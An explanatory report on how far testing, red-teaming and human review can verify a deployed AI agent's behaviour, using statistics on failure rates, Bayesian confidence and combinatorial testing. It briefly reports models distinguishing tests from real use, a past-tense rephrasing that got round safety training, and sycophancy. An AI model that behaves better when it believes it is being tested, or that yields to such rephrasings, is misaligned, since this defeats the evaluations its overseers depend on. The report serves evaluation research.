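# Limits of Testing and Human Review for Verifying AI System Behaviour Before Deployment

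## What it means to verify an AI system before release

Verifying an AI system means gathering evidence that it behaves as a stated claim describes. Before release, most of that evidence comes from tests and human review. In a test, the developer gives the system an input or a whole simulated situation and compares what it does with what it should have done. In a review, a person reads the record of a session and judges it. Both give the developer only a sample of the system's behaviour, from which it must draw conclusions about everything the system will do once deployed. How well the sample supports those conclusions depends on what the developer is verifying and how much it wants to claim.

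### The model and the system around it

An AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and produces text. Customers almost never use a model on its own. A developer writes instructions for it, connects it to tools such as a database or a payment service, and sets permissions for what it may do with them. The system is the whole assembled product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

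The same model can behave differently in different systems. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) imagine two medical tools built on the same model. One passes the user's question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Given a question about a drug interaction, the first tool answers and the second holds back, and a hospital could not learn which to expect by testing the model alone. They write this as B = f(M, S, C), where B is behaviour in use, M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it (the "scaffolding") and C is the setting, including the users and whoever oversees the system. Tests of M can therefore establish B only if S and C stay fixed.

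The effect of scaffolding varies widely. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored six models on four safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into pieces and merges the partial answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, but it also removed the multiple-choice options from most of the pieces, so the models were partly answering a different question. Some models' scores changed much more than the average. On a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Because the effect differs so much between models, a developer can't apply a standard correction to a model's published score and has to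 test the configuration it plans to release.

The example throughout this report is a shop's customer-service agent. An agent is a system that acts through tools as well as replying. This one reads orders, issues refunds and edits customer records in 200,000 sessions a day. A session is one customer's conversation from start to finish. The developer is verifying the model together with the shop's refund policy, the refund tool and the permission to write to the customer database. If the shop raises the agent's refund limit from £50 to £500, the system needs verifying again even though the model hasn't changed.

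The shop tolerates one serious failure in 100,000 sessions, which comes to two a day, or about 730 a year. A serious failure means a refund to the wrong person, a change to the record of a customer who never asked for one, or the disclosure of one customer's details to another. Curt replies and clumsy explanations of the returns policy don't count. Somebody has to write this list before testing starts, so that testers know which outcomes break the stated claim and count as failures.

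Failures of this kind do appear in tests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through simulated customer-service work and found that the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds. They also point out that a person approves a coding assistant's work before it takes effect, but no one approves the work of an automated service agent. So a refund is final when the agent issues it.

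### Why reading the code does not settle it

A conventional refund program would contain a line of code that compares the person receiving the money with the person who paid, and an engineer could read it and know what happens in every case. The agent's model contains no such line. Programmers wrote a training procedure, which adjusted the model's billions of numbers until its outputs fitted the examples. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to an output, and that the available techniques for explaining how a model works rely on major simplifications.

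Verification is also harder because the same question can get different answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always picks the most likely option, but the answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to how busy the server is. The server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order affects the result because computers round as they go. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The differences are usually far smaller than that, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words is picked, and everything after that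 word may then change.

Engineers can remove this variation by making the calculations independent of batch size. That makes a test repeatable, but the result doesn't show how the agent will handle inputs the developer never tried, and the agent accepts any text. A message of 20 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10⁸⁰ forms. Most are gibberish, but many of the sensible ones mean the same thing, and models do not reliably treat them alike. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still succeed or fail on a task depending on how the instruction is phrased, even though most of them coped well with broken tools and error messages.

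### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose the shop's developer has finished testing and wants to report the result. It could make any of these claims:

1. The agent committed no serious failure in the tests that the developer ran.
2. The agent passes the developer's test suite.
3. The agent will rarely commit a serious failure in use (no more than once in 100,000 sessions).
4. The agent cannot commit a serious failure.

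People slide easily from one to the next, and each needs evidence that the one before it didn't.

"No failure seen" is a claim about past sessions. Transcripts, the records of each session's inputs, outputs and actions, are enough to support it if someone checked them for the right thing. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a set of 555 simulated business tasks, describes a run in which an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. The agent's reply was acceptable, and it had called the required tools in the required order. The duplicate was exposed only by a check of the final database, which showed a loyalty balance of 310 instead of 155. Without that check, a developer would have truthfully reported seeing no failure.

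To claim that the agent *passes a suite*, the developer also needs a fixed version of the system, a rule for what counts as a pass, and repeated runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the top scorer, passed exactly 480 of the 555 tasks in each of two successive rounds of the same benchmark, but 15 tasks went from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. A language model also plays the customer in these tests, so some of the changes may be due to that model rather than the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports even less consistent results, with only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passing on every repeat.

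The claim that matters to the shop is the one about use, which is a much bigger step. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares it to a driving exam: most of us know someone who passed but drives badly. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the developer must run enough tests to tell a low failure rate from luck, the test inputs must represent real use, and good behaviour must carry over to cases outside the test set, so that a pass reflects more than familiarity with certain phrasings.

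Kaur explains why more testing can't make up for unrepresentative inputs. Let Q be the mix of test inputs and P the mix of inputs in real use. Suppose the agent fails only in some region A, which is very rare under Q and very common under P. Then the agent can pass every test and still fail in most real sessions. For the shop, A might be households in which two customers share a name and an address. If the developer's invented customers all have different names, even a million clean tests provide no evidence about such households. The developer needs a separate reason to believe that P resembles Q.

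The mismatch can also make a system look worse than it is. On the tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* that include explicit prohibitions, Banerjee and colleagues found that systems respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials, which means they violated one in roughly one trial in eleven. The shop tolerates one serious failure in 100,000 sessions. But these tasks include adversarial requests and requests that the system should refuse, some of the recorded violations were attempts that the tool blocked, and most real customers only ask where their parcel is. The one-in-eleven rate is therefore not a reliable forecast for the shop, though it hardly supports a claim of one in 100,000 either.

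No number of passed tests can show that the agent *cannot* fail, and one reproduced failure refutes that claim. To support it, the developer would need an argument that covers every possible input, and nobody has one for the model itself. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Even in aviation, the standard is that catastrophic errors be extremely rare, not impossible. The US regulator's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one per billion flight hours.

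Engineers can verify that an AI system cannot take a particular action if ordinary software around the model blocks it. If the payment service rejects every refund to a card other than the one that paid, an engineer can verify that rule by reading it, and the rule holds whatever the model does. Banerjee and colleagues audit something similar when they check whether an agent can reach a forbidden tool at all. These barriers seem to me too obvious to skip, but they cover only what somebody thought to block. A payment rule, for example, does not protect the customer records.

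The higher the stakes, the stronger the claim a developer needs. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers deliberately built a case against one of Google DeepMind's safety arguments. They contended that behavioural tests alone are not enough for a high-stakes release of a model whose workings nobody can inspect. It also helps to choose the claim early, because information about use and failures may be impossible to recover later if nobody collected it from the start (*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, 2026).

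### The usual sequence before release

Developers usually begin with automated tests, since a program can run and score thousands of them without supervision. Next, in red-teaming, people or other models search for inputs that make the system fail. Reviewers read a selection of the transcripts. Outside evaluators may run their own tests, examine the developer's evidence and request more, though their access varies. Then somebody decides whether to release the system, to whom and with which permissions. The steps overlap, and a bad result at any of them can send the system back for changes.

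OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists offline tests, internal and external attempts to get around the model's rules, repeat tests of attacks that had worked before, and new rounds of automated red-teaming. OpenAI had delayed the model over its ability to carry out cyberattacks, then released it in stages in September 2026, starting with a limited set of organisations (The Next Web, 2026).

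Bengio and colleagues count a developer's internal use of an AI system as deployment, as well as its public release, and they note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. If the developer of the shop's agent lets its own support desk use it on live accounts, a misdirected refund costs somebody real money. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that even systems under evaluation can harm organisations that do not train, test or host them. Verification therefore has to begin before the agent has access to real accounts.

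### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real use. Part of the reason is that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to, for instance because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

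When researchers trained models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A shop might well ask for a warmer tone, and its developer could rerun the standard benchmarks afterwards and miss the increase in errors. Developers also can't foresee every way a model might fail. In another study, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

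The evidence in their report dates from before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the latest from mid-2026. They found far fewer rule violations among the newest models, but overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly. These results are suggestive at best, because the study used only two benchmarks, and the customer-service one had just 26 usable tasks.

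Four constraints explain the gap for the shop. Serious failures are rare, so a thousand test sessions would probably show none even if the agent failed ten times as often as the shop tolerates. Exhaustive checking would take too many tests. If sessions differed in only ten respects, with five possibilities for each, there would be nearly 9.8 million combinations, not counting differences in what customers type. Some of the agent's actions have side effects, changes outside its assigned task, that the test doesn't record. Finally, people can review only a limited number of transcripts. At five minutes each, reading a single day's sessions would take about 2,000 reviewers a full working day.

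## Working out how many tests a claim needs

Suppose the developer of the shop's agent runs 1,000 simulated sessions and sees no serious failure. The agent may be very reliable, or it may have been lucky. An agent that seriously fails once in 500 sessions on average would still get through 1,000 sessions cleanly about 13.5% of the time. The developer can't determine the exact failure rate from clean tests, but can calculate which rates are too high to be plausible.

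### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's failure rate and n the number of test sessions. If every session has the same chance p of a serious failure, and the result of one session has no bearing on the next, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians reject a failure rate if it would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one that solves

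(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A thousand clean sessions therefore put an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. At 200,000 sessions a day, that would allow up to 600 serious failures a day, while the shop tolerates two. To support the shop's claim of one in 100,000, the developer needs 3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 clean sessions, or a day and a half of traffic. A claim of one in 10 million would require 30 million clean sessions, or 150 days of traffic.

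As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the resulting "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of a clean run would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. To get a probability of that kind, the developer would also have to state how likely it thought each failure rate was before testing.

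Good agents often fail this test too. An agent that fails once in 200,000 sessions, half as often as the shop tolerates, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 sessions without a failure. One that fails once in a million has a 74% chance. To be reasonably sure of passing, the developer needs either an agent much better than it claims or a test that allows some failures.

Allowing for one failure means adding up the chance of no failures and the chance of exactly one:

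(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is about 4.74/n, so the shop's claim now needs 474,000 sessions. The same method gives the requirement for larger numbers of failures.

| Serious failures seen | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Sessions needed to claim 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 775,000 |

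The developer has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose it plans 300,000 sessions, sees one failure and only then extends the run to 474,000. An agent that fails at exactly the tolerated rate gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. More extensions would raise it further.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

Systems that must almost never fail require an impractically large number of tests. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) works through the case of software for uses such as aircraft control. Its model is essentially the one above. A program receives a stream of inputs, each with the same small probability p of causing a failure. If the program handles K inputs an hour for t hours, the probability that it fails at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ.

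The target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission, which means an average of one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and one failure is poor evidence about the rate. By the rule of three, the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without any failure to support the target with 95% confidence.

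Engineers can lower a program's failure rate by fixing bugs as they find them, but reaching a very low target this way can take an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli estimated how much by extrapolating from published data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it to the required rate, which is about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs for a program that handles ten inputs a second. The line reached that rate after 23 fixes. But engineers can only fix a bug after it causes a failure, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. The other five programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

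Adding a second model to review every refund could reduce the number of tests needed, but only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the shop's agent. Suppose the agent attempts a wrong refund in one session in 1,000, and the second model misses one wrong refund in 100. Multiplying the two rates then gives one in 100,000, which is what the shop tolerates, and the developer could measure each rate with a few thousand tests. However, two models that learned from similar text may well misread the same confusing message, which would make the multiplication invalid.

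Butler and Finelli made this objection about programs written by separate teams. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Testing may not reveal this dependence in a more reliable system. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would imply a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours. If the versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

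The shop's target is much looser than an aircraft's. Testing can check a target of one in 100,000 sessions, and may be able to check one in 10 million. The 1993 argument rules out measurement for the strictest targets, so a developer making claims that strict about an AI system needs other evidence.

### What 271 million driverless miles support

Self-driving cars are a good check on these calculations because one company has now driven about the distance that statisticians once said was needed. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety through road testing alone. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet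 of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Estimating the death rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to know the rate to within 20%, because the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the count. If the cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A study would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, if they are. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so studying them takes far fewer miles. Putting a limit on the injury rate would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, and detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million.

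By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for crashes not reported to the police. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent, with about three where human drivers would have had about 58. The table above gives an upper limit of 0.029 per million miles for three events over this distance, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

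Waymo's mileage doesn't yet directly establish a lower death rate. Its published comparison counts deaths only together with serious injuries. Even with no deaths, the mileage would be about 4 million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million. The low number of serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but that is an inference from a different kind of harm.

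Waymo's benchmarks are its own, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried one out in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, which ordinary drivers rarely do. The researchers therefore read 736 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether each crash would have led a reasonable person to call the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of that kind in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the reduction for crashes with injuries was 81%, very close to Waymo's figure.

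The check isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage, and it relies on subjective judgements about what people would report. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the comparison is with the average for all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The check also adds very little evidence about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports, but by the rule of three, 50 million miles without one only limits the rate to 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national average.

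Waymo also collected these miles in a working taxi service. The company describes them as retrospective evidence and bases its decision to release a new configuration on other grounds, before those miles are driven. The cars had to be on the road already to produce the statistics that would have justified putting them there, which is one reason developers release systems in stages.

### Running many copies at once

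A car has to drive its miles in real time, whereas a developer can copy an AI agent and test it in thousands of simulated shops at once. This is a good reply to the pessimists, and Butler and Finelli's own calculations partly support it. They worked out the testing time for the same one-in-a-billion target if each test took a tenth of a second, and varied how often the system receives an input in real use:

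| Inputs in real use | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A system that handles few inputs per mission can fail more often per input and still meet the target, so it needs fewer tests. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers could feasibly run enough tests to verify even that target if the system was very slow and could be tested very quickly. They did not pursue this case because flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, and because slower systems usually take longer to process each input, which slows testing.

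The shop is in that fortunate position because its target applies to whole sessions, and a simulated session takes minutes. If each takes five minutes and costs 10p in computing, a thousand copies would finish 300,000 sessions in 25 hours for £30,000. The 30 million sessions for the stricter claim would take ten thousand copies a little over ten days and cost £3 million, which a large company could afford.

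Copying makes it easy to run many sessions, but someone still has to decide whether each one was clean. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, even for programs with numerical outputs. At five minutes a transcript, one person would need about 14 working years to read 300,000 sessions and about 1,400 to read 30 million. The developer can automate some of this work, for example with a short program that checks whether each refund went to the customer who paid. But no simple program can tell whether the agent disclosed something about another customer in the middle of a polite paragraph, and human readers miss such disclosures too.

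### Using prior confidence

If judging is the bottleneck, the developer will want to use fewer sessions and draw on other evidence, such as its engineers' reading of the payment rules and any experience they have with earlier agents. Bayesian inference is the standard method for combining such evidence with test results. The developer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. It multiplies each probability by the chance of getting the test results at that rate, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

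The choice of prior strongly affects the result when there are few failures or none. Suppose the developer starts from ignorance and treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean sessions, the chance that the next m are also clean is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A clean record therefore gives only about even odds of another clean record of the same length, a kind of result that Littlewood and Strigini drew attention to in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). After 300,000 clean sessions, the shop would have about a 50% chance of getting through the next day and a half without a serious failure.

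By the same formula, 4,602 clean runs give a 99% chance that the next 46 will be clean. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, examined how much that conclusion depends on the exact shape of the prior. They divided the possible failure rates into three ranges, kept only the probability that the prior assigns to each, and looked for the least favourable prior that matched those three probabilities. With that prior, the number of clean runs required rose from 4,602 to 46,861, so a developer who can't defend the details of the original prior would need about ten times as many runs to make the same claim.

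This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. The developer states only beliefs that it can defend, and the calculation uses the worst prior that agrees with them. Zhao and colleagues apply it to a single belief: with probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the claim p. When all the tests are clean, the worst case puts the whole probability θ exactly at ε, so that the good system is only just good enough. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After n clean tests, the confidence in the claim is

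θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For driverless cars, they set the goal at a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 90% confident of this beforehand would need 69 million miles without a death to claim, with 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as people. That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million. Applied to the shop, with a goal of one failure in 10 million sessions, the formula gives these requirements:

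| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean sessions needed to claim 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 75,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 10% | 519,000 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the number of tests the developer needs by three quarters, but it is dangerous if nothing supports it. Suppose the developer puts its prior confidence at 90% when the evidence justifies only 10%. After 75,000 clean sessions it reports 95% confidence, but the same formula gives 19% when it starts from 10%. An agent that fails at exactly the tolerated rate would pass this shortened test 47% of the time. The method is "conservative" only in how it fills in the details of the prior, so it doesn't protect against a false belief that the developer supplies.

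Zhao and colleagues suggest two ways to justify the 90% figure. One is to look at similar systems that passed similar checks and find what share of them proved as safe as intended after long use. The other is to rely on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional means. For the shop, a fixed payment rule would justify high confidence, but only about refunds. A track record for the agent as a whole is harder to get. By the rule of three, showing that even one earlier agent had met the goal of one in 10 million would take 30 million clean sessions.

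Under this method, testing also cannot support a claim of a lower failure rate than the one the developer stated it believed beforehand. If the developer has grounds for confidence only in a rate of one in 10 million, no number of failure-free sessions will support a claim of one in 100 million. That seems right for a method meant to prevent unsupported claims, but it means developers have to justify very low failure rates before they begin testing.

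### When tests are not independent

All of these counts depend on each session being independent evidence. Suppose the developer writes 3,000 customer scenarios and runs each one 100 times, completing 300,000 sessions without a failure. If failures occur at random within any scenario, the rule of three gives a limit of one in 100,000. If the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, the 99 repeats of each add nothing, and the limit is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The real limit is somewhere between the two, but repeats may often add little, since the top scorer on Banerjee and colleagues' tasks seldom changed its result from one round to the next.

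Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, collect other reasons why failures may be linked. Inputs that cause failures tend to arrive together, and one failure can corrupt the system's internal state and cause the next. For example, the shop's agent could save one customer's address in another customer's record, which would mislead every later session that reads it. Salako and Zhao represent such links by adding a second number to the model, the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals the ordinary failure rate, the tests are independent. If it is higher, failures come in clusters, and a long run without failures may only mean that the test hasn't reached a cluster yet.

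They then consider an assessor who has some doubt about independence. In one of their examples, the assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to claim at most one failure in 10,000 uses. Clean tests raise the assessor's confidence at first, but after enough of them it starts to fall and continues to fall with further clean tests.

A simplified calculation for the shop shows how more clean sessions can lower confidence in the claim. Suppose the developer initially gives a 75% probability to an agent that fails once in a million sessions and 20% to one that fails just over once in 100,000. The remaining 5% goes to an unacceptable agent whose failures the tests can't reveal, perhaps because the simulated customers are too easy or the checking program has a bug. After 300,000 clean sessions, confidence in the claim rises from 75% to 90%. After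 three million, it drops to 43%. The good agent would be expected to fail about three times in that many sessions, so a clean record is more likely to mean that the tests are missing failures than that the agent is good.

For the same reason, Salako and Zhao find that a few failures in a long test can sometimes leave an assessor more confident than no failures would. Developers can reduce the doubt directly by restoring the customer database after every session, so that one error can't cause another, and by planting known failures to see whether the checks catch them. Both take much less effort than running millions more sessions, which would only make the problem worse.

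### After a change to the agent

The count also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Once the developer replaces the model, rewrites its instructions or gives it a new tool, the 300,000 clean sessions are evidence about a system the shop no longer uses. They still have some value because the new version probably resembles the old one, but how much depends on how sure the developer is that the change did no harm.

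Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a new version would need after the cars had driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough for the claim with 90% prior confidence. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million. For the shop, the same calculation gives about 21,000 sessions at 99% and about 190,000 at 80%, on top of the original 75,000.

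The new version needs more testing than the original did, even though it is probably no worse. Before testing the original, the developer was already 90% confident that it met a very strict goal. The developer has no such confidence in the new version, only the belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. If the worst case is a new version just above the tolerated rate, the old version's clean sessions don't help rule it out. For AI systems, even 80% confidence that the new version is no worse may be too high, since a change as harmless-looking as a warmer tone can make a model less accurate.

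Fixing a failure also changes the system. Salako and Muhammad, drawing on earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, describe keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assuming that the fix made no difference to reliability. This is more cautious than forgetting the failure and restarting the count at zero, as developers are tempted to do. Under the cautious approach, with the prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, the total rises from 4,602 runs to 9,229, slightly more than running the whole test twice. This caution particularly suits language models. An engineer who corrects a line of ordinary code can often see what else it affects, but a new sentence in the agent's instructions may change its behaviour in conversations unrelated to the original failure.

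The same problem affects Waymo's total. The company drove its 271.3 million miles over several years and in several cities, and Zhao and colleagues note that developers typically update driverless cars while testing them. Pooling the miles is reasonable if each version was at least as safe as the last, but the total alone can't show that. Results from one city may also not hold in another. TechSpot reports that in the IIHS data Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where the company was still testing and had driven little. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles there, and its reported injury-crash rate was 84% below the human benchmark. The early result may have been chance, but Waymo's good record in Phoenix could not have established whether it was.

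The more often the shop changes its agent, the less it can show from live traffic. To support a claim of one failure in 100,000, the shop must run the agent unchanged for a day and a half, which is easy to arrange. For a claim of one in 10 million, it must do so for 150 days, and it would never complete the count if it edited the agent's instructions every month.

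## Choosing what to check when not everything can be checked

The developer of the shop's agent can work out that it needs 300,000 clean sessions without knowing which sessions to run. There are far too many possible sessions to run them all.

### Counting the combinations

If sessions differ in only twenty yes-or-no conditions, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. The conditions might include whether the customer paid by gift card, whether the parcel has arrived, and whether the shop has already refunded part of the order. At 10p and five minutes a session, running each combination once would cost about £105,000 and take a thousand copies of the agent three and a half days. A large shop could afford that, but every further condition doubles the cost, which reaches £107 million at thirty conditions.

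One run per combination isn't enough either, because the agent may handle the same combination well 99 times and fail on the hundredth. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 300 clean runs per combination, which raises the total for twenty conditions to 315 million sessions and £31 million. Even then, each combination would be tested with only one wording of the customer's message, and nobody can list all the possible wordings.

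The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Tests therefore can't show that the agent will never fail, but they may still show that it rarely does. A developer that can't test everything needs a reason for testing some cases and leaving out others.

### Testing every pair of conditions

Engineers who test ordinary software have such a reason, since most bugs depend on only a few conditions at once. A refund program that depends on twenty yes-or-no conditions might fail whenever the customer paid by gift card and the shop has already refunded part of the order, whatever the other eighteen conditions are. Any test in which both conditions are true will expose that bug. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has four settings, so there are 760 settings to cover. A single test covers 190 of them, one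 for each pair.

Eight tests can cover all 760. In the first test, every condition is off. In the other seven, the engineer switches each condition on in exactly four tests and gives every condition a different set of four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, enough for twenty conditions. Any two conditions are both on in at least one test, because two sets of four must overlap when there are only seven tests. Because the sets differ, each condition is also on in some test where the other is off. The first test covers the case where both are off.

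Engineers call a set of tests like this a covering array. The reduction in tests is even greater when conditions have more settings. A factory system with 20 controls and 10 settings for each has 10²⁰ combinations, but fewer than 200 tests cover every pair of settings.

The evidence for this approach comes from records of real failures. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes studies between 1999 and 2004 in which most software failures depended on only one or two conditions, progressively fewer on three or more, and almost none on more than six. Testing every pair of conditions would have caught 97% of 109 medical device failures. This is less effective for more complicated software: in early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, just over 70% of the documented failures depended on one or two conditions.

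NIST recommends covering every combination of four to six conditions. It calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but concedes that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect. Even with twenty conditions, covering every triple takes at most 69 tests, and covering every group of six takes fewer than 1,000.

This pattern may not carry over well to language models. It was observed in handwritten programs, which branch on a few named conditions. The shop's model has no such branches, and each word it produces can depend on anything earlier in the conversation. It might fail only when the customer paid by gift card, shares a surname with another customer, is angry and opens with a long story about a birthday. A tester would probably not think to list the last two conditions. The original studies also ended in 2004, before anyone built an agent on a language model, so they give no direct evidence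 either way.

The method is still cheap enough to use. Running each of the 69 tests 300 times would take 20,700 sessions and cost about £2,000. If the agent fails any one test in 1% or more of runs, the developer has at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But a clean result wouldn't support a claim about the failure rate in live use, because the mix of tests doesn't match the mix of real sessions.

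### Proving a property of a network

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. In neural-network verification, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property that the output should have. A program then tries to prove that every input in the set produces an output with that property, or to find a counterexample.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an early landmark, examined 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network took in five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and its output was advice to turn or to carry on. The paper proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, which no number of test flights could have established.

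Such proofs are hard because a network's calculation can split into a very large number of cases. Each node in these networks adds up its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If the engineer knew which nodes had positive sums, the rest would be linear arithmetic. But each sum could be positive or negative, so n nodes give up to 2ⁿ cases. The aircraft networks had 300 nodes each, which makes up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

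In practice, a program can skip most of the cases. For instance, if the input to a node must lie between −3 and −1, the node's output is always zero, so the program doesn't need to split the node into two cases. The best current tools calculate such limits for every layer and split a node only where the limits are too loose to give an answer.

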